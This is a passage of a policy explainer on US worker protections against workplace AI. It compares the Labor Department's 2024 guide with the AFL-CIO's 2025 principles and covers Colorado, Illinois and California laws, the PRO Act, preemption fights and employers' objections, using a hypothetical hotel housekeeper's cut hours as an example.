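Sonderling has also supported business-friendly regulation and programs that encourage employers to audit themselves, according to *Trump taps acting Secretary Sonderling to lead DOL* (Tornone, 2026). The 2024 guide had asked for independent audits of AI systems that affect workers. Democratic Senator Patty Murray criticized his wider record at the hearing. She pointed to the department's repeal of a Biden-era overtime rule that a judge had already blocked, and said the department had fired most of the staff who protect federal contractors' workers from discrimination.

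In 2026, the department is also developing an AI curriculum for American students with the National Science Foundation and the Education Department, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department eyes AI curriculum akin to China’s teachings*. The department does not appear to have replaced the 2024 guide's advice on electronic monitoring, notice to workers, human review or appeals.

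## What enforceable protections does the AFL-CIO want instead?

The AFL-CIO was already asking for binding rules ten months before the Labor Department published the Principles. In July 2023, the Biden administration announced that several large technology companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. Shuler welcomed the companies' cooperation but called it "only a first step" in the AFL-CIO's statement that day. She wanted laws that put "the protection of workers and consumers at the very center". The Best Practices guide she endorsed the following year was weaker than the laws she had asked for.

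The AFL-CIO set out its own position in its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025, nine months after Trump revoked Biden's order. The initiative combined eight principles with a nationwide education and mobilization program. The federation described it as a blueprint for employers and legislators.

### The 2025 principles beside the 2024 guide

The AFL-CIO's principles cover much of the same ground as the department's guide.

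| Subject | Best Practices guide, 2024 | AFL-CIO principles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Employers tell workers before using AI that affects them | Workers know what data employers collect and how they use it, and get advance notice of job cuts |
| Consent | Workers consent before their data leaves the business | Workers opt in to the collection and use of their data |
| Human review | Employers do not rely solely on AI for significant employment decisions | A person reviews automated decisions, and workers can use their professional judgment to override AI |
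| Appeal | Workers can appeal to a human and get a remedy | Workers have a right to appeal decisions on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing, without retaliation |
| Bargaining | Employers with unionized workers bargain in good faith | Labor and management negotiate the adoption of new technology |
| Penalties | None | Legal liability, with "significant financial penalties" |

The federation and the department are closest on human review and appeals. The federation asks for much more on consent, but the department was more precise on notice. It listed what employers should tell workers about a new system, whereas the federation doesn't say when an employer has to announce one, perhaps because it expects negotiations to come first. The department also wanted independent audits with published results, while the federation asks only for testing before and during use.

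Some of the AFL-CIO's demands have little or no counterpart in the guide. The federation wants income support for people who lose their jobs to AI, payment for creative workers when companies use their material to train AI, and a place for unions in publicly funded AI research.

The largest difference from the Labor Department's principles is legal force. The federation wants AI companies and employers that harm workers to remedy the harm and face penalties high enough to change their behavior. But it does not say which agency would enforce this, how large the fines would be, or whether workers could sue on their own. The federation's principles are demands that bind nobody until a legislature or a union contract adopts them.

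### A scheduling system that nobody announced

Suppose a hotel starts using AI software to set its housekeepers' shifts and doesn't tell them. One housekeeper's hours fall from 38 a week to 25, and her manager can't explain why.

Under the 2024 guide, the hotel should have told her about the system, explained the system's role if it was a principal basis for the decision, and let her appeal to a human. If she had shown her manager the guide, the manager could have ignored it without penalty, even when the department was still promoting it. She would have a legal claim only if the hotel had broken a law, for example by cutting her hours because of her age.

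If her union contract requires notice of new technology, her union can file a grievance, the formal complaint that most union contracts provide for. If the hotel doesn't settle, the union can usually take the case to a neutral arbitrator whose decision binds both sides. She might get only a meeting and an explanation while the software keeps running if the contract requires nothing beyond notice, but she could win back pay if it also guarantees minimum hours. The union may also be able to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, since employers already have to bargain over hours.

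Under a statute, the answer depends on the state. In Colorado, the governor signed the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on May 14, 2026, replacing a broader 2024 law that had never taken effect. The new law's main duties start on January 1, 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers software that materially influences a "consequential decision", including one about someone's access to a job or pay for it. It excludes "routine scheduling" that has no material effect on such things, so it probably wouldn't cover moving the housekeeper from mornings to evenings. It is more likely to cover cutting a third of her hours, and with them her pay, but the hotel could dispute that.

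If the law does apply, the hotel has to give notice before using the software, though a prominent public posting is enough. If a decision harms her, the hotel has 30 days to tell her in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. She can ask the hotel to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the software and cannot simply default to its output, but the hotel has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

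If the hotel does none of this, the new law gives her no right to sue. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must first give a business 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. A fine might persuade the hotel to post a notice but would not by itself restore her hours.

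She might do better in Illinois, where a law on AI in employment took effect on January 1, 2026. Employers there have to notify employees when they use AI in employment decisions, including those about terms and conditions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*. That could well include her shifts. According to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, the AI provisions have no enforcement scheme of their own, but individuals can already enforce the act by filing a charge or a lawsuit.

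It is less clear what notice an Illinois employer has to give. In May the Illinois Department of Human Rights announced proposed rules on when and how to notify workers, in *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026). In June it temporarily withdrew them and canceled the public hearing, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The statute still requires employers to give notice. The draft rules would have made failure to do so a violation in itself, as Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* explains. That would have helped a worker who could not prove discrimination.

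Neither state requires the hotel to negotiate before it installs the software.

### Bargaining and the PRO Act

The AFL-CIO's first principle is about bargaining, which its unions can pursue without waiting for a new law. But bargaining reaches few workers, since only about 10% of US workers are unionized, according to Gruenberg (2026), in *AFL-CIO's Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing*, a report in the pro-labor outlet People's World. Winning a union election doesn't protect workers immediately either. Jody Calemine, the federation's legislative director, told a House subcommittee on December 3, 2026, that workers wait an average of 431 days between union recognition and a first contract.

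The federation wants Congress to pass the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, its top legislative priority. The bill would raise fines on employers that break labor law, ban mandatory anti-union meetings, and send employers and unions to arbitration if they failed to agree on a first contract in time. It is a general labor bill, so it would affect AI mainly by giving more workers a union contract that could address it.

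In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, an Economic Policy Institute brief of November 30, 2026, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions enable them to win the protections they need. The brief is part of a series with the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute and two other groups. It cites contracts that already limit surveillance or protect workers from displacement. These contracts show that bargaining can produce such terms, but not how often it does.

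Republicans at the December hearing objected to the bill's effects on the balance of power between unions and employers. Virginia Foxx called it "incredibly radical and bizarre" and said unions would win every strike if it passed. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and several promised to bring the bill up quickly. In early December, with three races undecided, they had 259 seats, which is enough to pass the bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds needed there to override a veto by Trump.

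### State laws

In the summer of 2025, the AFL-CIO created a task force of its state federations to promote state and local AI laws. The leaders of its Massachusetts and California federations, Chrissy Lynch and Lorena Gonzalez, co-chair the task force.

Gonzalez's organization has had the most success so far. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its bill on automated management in 2025. In June 2026 Lynch was still criticizing him, this time over an executive order on AI that she called "just more research, and what we need is action", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. On September 30, Newsom signed a revised version of the vetoed bill, along with several other bills.

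The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) says the revised law, SB 947, bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data. Another of the laws requires employers to tell workers more about layoffs caused by AI, and others ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the use of AI to infer workers' emotional states. As the state federation describes them, these laws would not help a housekeeper whose hours were cut, because SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal.

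Shuler endorsed the package on behalf of the national federation. She contrasted it with the "self-regulation" that she said the Trump administration had promoted at a meeting with technology executives the day before. But she said there was "still a long way to go" in California and nationwide.

### Federal law and preemption

In Congress, much of the federation's work on AI has been to defend the states' power to regulate it. In 2025 the AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* urged the House to reject a "particularly reckless provision" in Trump's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI regulations. In a June letter to the Senate, the AFL-CIO (2025) and many of its member unions called the states "our last line of defense" while Congress failed to regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

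Supporters of preemption (federal law overriding state law) tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, but failed again. Shuler (2025) had urged representatives to oppose "any federal preemption provisions", warning that they would roll back existing protections.

The federation wants a federal law, as long as states can go further. In April 2026 it signed a joint letter to Congress that said federal legislation "should be a floor, not a ceiling" (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signatories wanted basic protections for workers in states that had not acted, and feared that a fixed national standard would soon be out of date.

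That position came under pressure in June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would block for three years state laws on the development of AI models, but not state laws on how people use AI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). States would also keep their powers over labor protection, civil rights and privacy. The sponsors were still collecting comments at that point and had not formally introduced the bill.

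The leaders of the teachers' union AFT and the flight attendants' union AFA-CWA gave the draft act a "hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They said they were echoing an AFL-CIO statement, so the federation seems to have opposed the draft too, but the text of that statement has not been found.

On its face, the draft would have left most of the federation's state agenda alone, because rules on notice, human review and workplace surveillance govern the use of AI. It posed a greater risk to state rules on how developers build their systems. The federation also had reason to distrust promised exceptions, because its June 2025 letter had said that those in the earlier ban were too narrow to save any real safeguards.

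The presidents of the AFT and the Teamsters, a union outside the AFL-CIO, praised Senator Mark Kelly's bill to tax technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). The AFL-CIO itself is not known to have endorsed it.

### The 2026 convention and the midterms

At their June 2026 convention in Minneapolis, delegates from the AFL-CIO's unions made the October principles part of a wider campaign. *Resolution 7* calls for "worker-centered legislation in every state" and a stronger safety net for people who lose work. It also demands that public and private employers bargain over "the development and deployment of AI", which goes further than the bargaining federal labor law already requires of private employers.

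The delegates also endorsed economic policies that let workers share in the gains from technology, but did not say which ones. Around the time of the convention, Shuler told Semafor that she was skeptical of a popular proposal for AI companies to give the government shares and let the public benefit from the returns.

In April, Shuler had already said that unions would make AI guardrails a key issue in the midterm elections (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). In May, the federation released data showing that workers supported limits on workplace AI by wide margins and trusted unions more than either party on the subject (Ryan, 2026, *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*). The federation had an obvious interest in that result. The Democrats' victory in the House in November gives the federation a friendlier audience, but does not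 show that AI decided many votes.

Unions disagree most openly about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Construction unions get a lot of work from them. The president of the office workers' union OPEIU has argued that labor should oppose building them because of the technology they make possible, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In *Resolution 7*, the federation accepted data centers on conditions, including union labor and a fair contribution to energy and water costs. Lynch and other leaders at the convention rejected a moratorium on construction.

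The AFL-CIO can more easily unite its members behind rules on how employers use AI than behind a call for slower AI growth, which would put it at odds with some of them.

### The employers' case

Business groups object to the cost and timing of binding rules. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to wait at least 12 months after publishing its final rules before applying them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The state planned to apply them from January 1, shortly after publishing the final version. The Chamber also complained that the state had not estimated compliance costs. Other business groups said the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

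The complaint about timing is reasonable. Colorado's attorney general had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that this would not bind future enforcement and gave businesses "nothing concrete to plan against". Workers could similarly object that the Best Practices guide is not binding and gives them nothing concrete to rely on.

Employers also say that detailed rules create paperwork. The law firm Proskauer called the requirements of Colorado's first AI law "onerous", citing its risk management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews. The legislature dropped many of these requirements in a new law. Proskauer then advised employers to consider changing how they use their tools so that the new law would not apply. Managers could respond by making more decisions themselves, as the federation wants, or they could just describe the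 software's role differently.

Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said in an emailed statement reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the AFL-CIO's efforts to limit "AI-driven productivity" would slow wage and economic growth. He wanted unions to push for better programs for displaced workers instead.

When she launched the October principles, Shuler answered that the country faces a "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights. The federation and Atkinson both want better programs for displaced workers, but they disagree about whether those programs are enough. His argument is strongest against rules that keep people in particular jobs, such as a new California law that forbids replacing California State University faculty with AI. It is much weaker against requiring notice or an appeal to a human, because the hotel could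 still use its scheduling software.

Management lawyers such as Kelley prefer enforcing existing laws. The federation replies that discriminatory systems are hard to detect and challenge. The housekeeper, for example, could not easily bring an age discrimination case over software she had never heard of.

The need for flexibility is a stronger objection. Bargaining partly answers it, since each union and employer can write terms that fit their own workplace. But about nine in ten workers have no union to bargain for them, so the federation needs legislation that sets at least minimum protections for them.
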